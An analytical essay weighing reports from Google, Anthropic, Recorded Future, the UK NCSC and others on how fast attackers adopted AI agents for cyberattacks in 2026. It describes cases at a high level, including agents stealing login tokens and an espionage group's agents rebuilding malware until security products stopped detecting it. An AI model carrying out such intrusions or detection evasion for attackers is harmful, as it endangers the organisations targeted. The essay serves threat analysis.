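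| Some ARTEX intrusions (FBI) | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under three hours |
| Cloud break-in (Anthropic) | Use of one stolen developer token | Full administrative control | About three hours |
| Theft through a software provider (Anthropic) | Not specified | Copying of login tokens for more than 40 companies | About 34 hours |

In the 34-hour theft, the attackers obtained more than 2,100 sets of tokens, and Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". The attackers had also taken data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. This theft took longer than the others, but a fair comparison would divide the time by the amount of work, which has no common unit. Counting stolen credentials, for example, would treat breaking into a well-defended bank the same as collecting a key left on a public website.

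A larger problem is that none of these figures is compared with a similar attack by people working without AI. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts followed by extortion, so some of its affiliates' speed may have come from practice. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", or how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. It concluded that several campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. Anthropic knows the cases well, but this conclusion rests on its judgment of how the attacks would have gone without AI.

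In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group had agents check repeatedly throughout an operation whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, a well-known group.

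Replacing tools quickly may matter more to attackers than breaking in quickly. Defenders often slow an attacker down by learning to recognize a tool, which forces the attacker to spend days or weeks writing another. If agents can do that work overnight, a new detection rule delays attackers much less. Anthropic claimed that attackers could now get past detections faster than defenders deploy them, but it added "at least in theory" and didn't say how long a cycle takes.

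Attacks may also start sooner after a flaw becomes public, which an attack's duration doesn't measure. Recorded Future identified 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first report of its exploitation was 31 days, but the average was 564 days because attackers were still using some very old flaws. For 38% of the flaws, exploitation began before publication or within a week of it. These figures predate the reports on ARTEX and exploit_agent, so they can serve as a baseline. If systems like exploit_agent become common, the median should fall in later periods.

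Otto reported GTIG's view that the new tools give up stealth for speed, which makes them less attractive to spies. A future report of many slow, quiet intrusions would not prove that attackers were using agents less, because they might have told the agents to wait.

### Why Google's reports can't measure spread

GTIG hasn't published how many attacks it examined for each issue of the AI Threat Tracker or how many of them involved agents. It does publish yearly counts of the zero-days that attackers exploited, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

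The difference is reasonable because a zero-day usually receives an entry in a public catalog and a fix from the software's maker, so analysts can agree on what to count. Nobody keeps a catalog of attacks by agents. Investigators may not recognize such an attack, and they would also have to decide whether to count one in which agents did only the scanning.

GTIG also chooses striking cases, as expected in a report meant to warn people about new dangers. Suppose that in each quarter of 2026 it learned of 1,000 attacks, and agents did much of the work in ten of them. It might describe none of the ten in one report, one in the next and four in the third. Readers would then see rapid growth even though the number of such attacks had stayed the same.

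Changes in the sources could have a similar effect. The February cases came largely from Gemini accounts, but Google's descriptions of the September and November issues mention both Gemini and "other non-Google tools". If GTIG also gets better at finding exposed servers like Recon's, it will report more agents even if attackers don't use them more often.

Some of these problems make adoption look faster than it was, while the delay before publication and GTIG's limited view of other companies' models make it look later. Together, the two kinds of error could make the increase look too steep. If GTIG missed agents in late 2025 and learned to recognize them during 2026, its reports would show too little use at first and then a sudden rise.

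Google's commercial interest may also affect which cases it picks and how it describes them. Its notice about the November issue has the page title "Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense." Inventing cases would be much riskier, since Microsoft, Amazon and the FBI investigate the same attackers.

### Anthropic and Recorded Future on the spread of agents

Anthropic and Recorded Future published reports in September 2026 that overlap with GTIG's and at first seem to disagree with each other. Anthropic wrote that the approach used in its 2025 espionage case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including suspected state-backed groups, criminals and lone individuals. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations Anthropic described, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Recorded Future, by contrast, found that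 attackers in the first half of the year mostly used AI to add to their existing methods.

Anthropic's selection of cases explains part of the difference. The company said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. "Most" therefore refers only to these selected cases, which don't establish that agents carry out most attacks, or even most attacks that involve Claude.

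The closest Anthropic comes to a count is a separate study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic found that high-risk attackers no longer stood out by their technical skill but by orchestration, meaning how they organized the AI's work. The figure includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it would rise if detection improved, and one person may have owned several accounts. The study also covers only Claude and ends before the six-hour theft.

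Recorded Future's scale rates malware rather than attacks in general, and the company placed most of what it saw in the first three levels, which it calls experimentation, adoption and optimization. Its examples include PROMPTSPY and CANFAIL, which also appear in Google's reports, so the two companies' evidence is not fully independent. A malware scale may also leave out attacks in which someone runs a coding chatbot inside a victim's cloud, as in the six-hour theft. That theft took place during the period Recorded Future examined, but it would be hard to classify as malware.

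The two findings are compatible if a small but growing number of attackers had moved to agents while most had not. Anthropic's report also suggests how that number could grow. The espionage group had built its own software around Claude in 2025, but later attackers could download frameworks such as PentAGI that did much the same thing.

Neither report dates this change precisely. Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents the cases as a group, so its description would fit either a steady rise or a sudden one in August.

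### The rise in autumn 2026

The best evidence of spread comes from the autumn, some of it from public bodies that don't sell security products. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on security and helps them respond to attacks, announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported attacks with agentic frameworks, most prominently ARTEX. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked.

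Accounts from earlier in the autumn differed from the NCSC's. On September 22, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise it described to September.

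These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks could have increased while the total stayed about the same, if attackers were replacing old methods with agents. Or the rise may have been under way in September but gone unnoticed until victims investigated and reported it. Publicity may also have contributed, because more victims would have known what to look for after Google and the FBI described ARTEX. The NCSC's post, as Martin reported it, gives no figures to help distinguish between these explanations.

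Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52, or nearly eight times as many. Both figures count the same kind of report to the same regulator, so comparing them is more informative than a collection of cases.

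The Japanese total includes every kind of unauthorized access, so it isn't a count of attacks by agents, though many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The increase is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but a few big incidents could account for much of it, because 16 days is a short period and a break-in at one supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is further evidence that such campaigns are widespread, but it doesn't show how many there are. They may also have started earlier, and the FBI's November notice had already traced the misuse of ARTEX to August.

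The British, Japanese and American evidence broadly agrees. A sharp rise in the autumn would fit both the release of ARTEX in July and the NCSC's explanation that attackers could now combine ready-made frameworks with cheap open models or stolen access. One copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the system of whoever ran it, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Attackers who download each other's tools can become victims themselves, but there is no sign that this risk has slowed them much.

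### Google's wording compared with its cases

The wording of Google's reports is not a reliable measure of how fast attackers adopted AI. In November 2025, Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". Fourteen weeks later, in early 2026, its main finding was again productivity gains, and it described AI-enabled malware as experimental. Attackers' use of AI had probably not declined. Google seems to have described similar evidence more cautiously the second time.

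| Issue | Strong wording | Main evidence | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Attackers had gone beyond "productivity gains" | A few malware families in real operations | Too strong for most attackers |
| February 2026 | No "breakthrough capabilities" | Prompting by seven groups | A good match for what GTIG saw |
| May 2026 | "Industrial-scale application" | One zero-day exploit and thousands of prompts | Too strong |
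| September 2026 | Attackers had "moved beyond" simple prompting | The six-hour theft | Right for the main case, but not for most state-backed activity |
| November 2026 | "A significant threshold" | exploit_agent and several frameworks | Reasonable if it means that attacks by agents are no longer isolated |

The September issue contained both bold and cautious wording. Gizmodo quotes GTIG's statement that hackers "have moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" over the past quarter. SecurityBrief Asia reported from the same research that advanced attackers were starting to incorporate agents and testing frameworks. The second description fits the range of cases better, because the espionage group's own system never worked, as far as GTIG knew, and APT42 was still using AI to translate text.

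Google's November report begins by describing attackers who "increasingly move beyond basic prompting". The September sentence had described this shift as finished. The November wording, which describes it as ongoing, is more accurate, even though the report has a more dramatic title.

The November publicity also used the phrase "inflection point," as Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns*. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, for example from speeding up to slowing down. Finding one takes a series of measurements, and GTIG has published no such series for attacks by agents. In ordinary speech, the phrase means an important turning point, which is a fair description of the autumn but can't be checked in the same way.

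The November issue had stronger evidence than the May issue, and other organizations confirmed much of it. But Google had already worded its claims so strongly in May that it could hardly word them more strongly in November. Readers who had discounted the May claims might reasonably have discounted the November claims too, even though those deserved more attention.

### What Google had expected for 2026

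Google published its forecast for 2026 on November 4, 2025, the day before that month's issue of the tracker. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Greenberg (2025) writes that Google expected attackers to "move decisively from using AI as an exception to using it as the norm". Greenberg's summary mentions agents only as tools that companies and their security teams would use.

Five weeks later, after Anthropic had disclosed its espionage case, Google security adviser Crystal Lister made a more specific prediction. In the December 12 issue of the newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Lister predicted "the first sustained, automated campaigns" in which attackers' agents would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Lister cited the Anthropic case as evidence but described it as automating the writing of espionage code, whereas Anthropic had found that the AI also carried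 out attacks.

The prediction has held up well. Attackers used ARTEX in campaigns from August onwards, exploit_agent turned software updates into attacks, and agents running on Cairn found and used a zero-day against universities. It is less clear whether the agents generally worked faster than defenders could install fixes, because none of these cases includes measurements of both speeds.

Other predictions in the newsletter were more cautious. Bob Mechler, a Google director, wrote that the first major AI-driven breach might happen in 2026. Sri Gourisetti, an adviser, expected "malware bloat", a flood of AI-written malicious code that doesn't work properly. Google later admitted that some of the AI-written exploits failed, which is consistent with Gourisetti's prediction. So is Unit 42's finding that most of its AI-related malware samples had never appeared on a customer's computer.

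Google had published Lister's forecast of automated campaigns two months before GTIG reported in its February issue that it had seen no agents in real attacks. GTIG's caution therefore doesn't show that agents took Google by surprise.

The broader forecast, that AI would become the norm for attackers, is harder to check. Hultquist's assumption in September that all attackers use AI fits this forecast, but it also came from Google and was not a count. A yearly survey of how many break-ins involved AI would be a better test.
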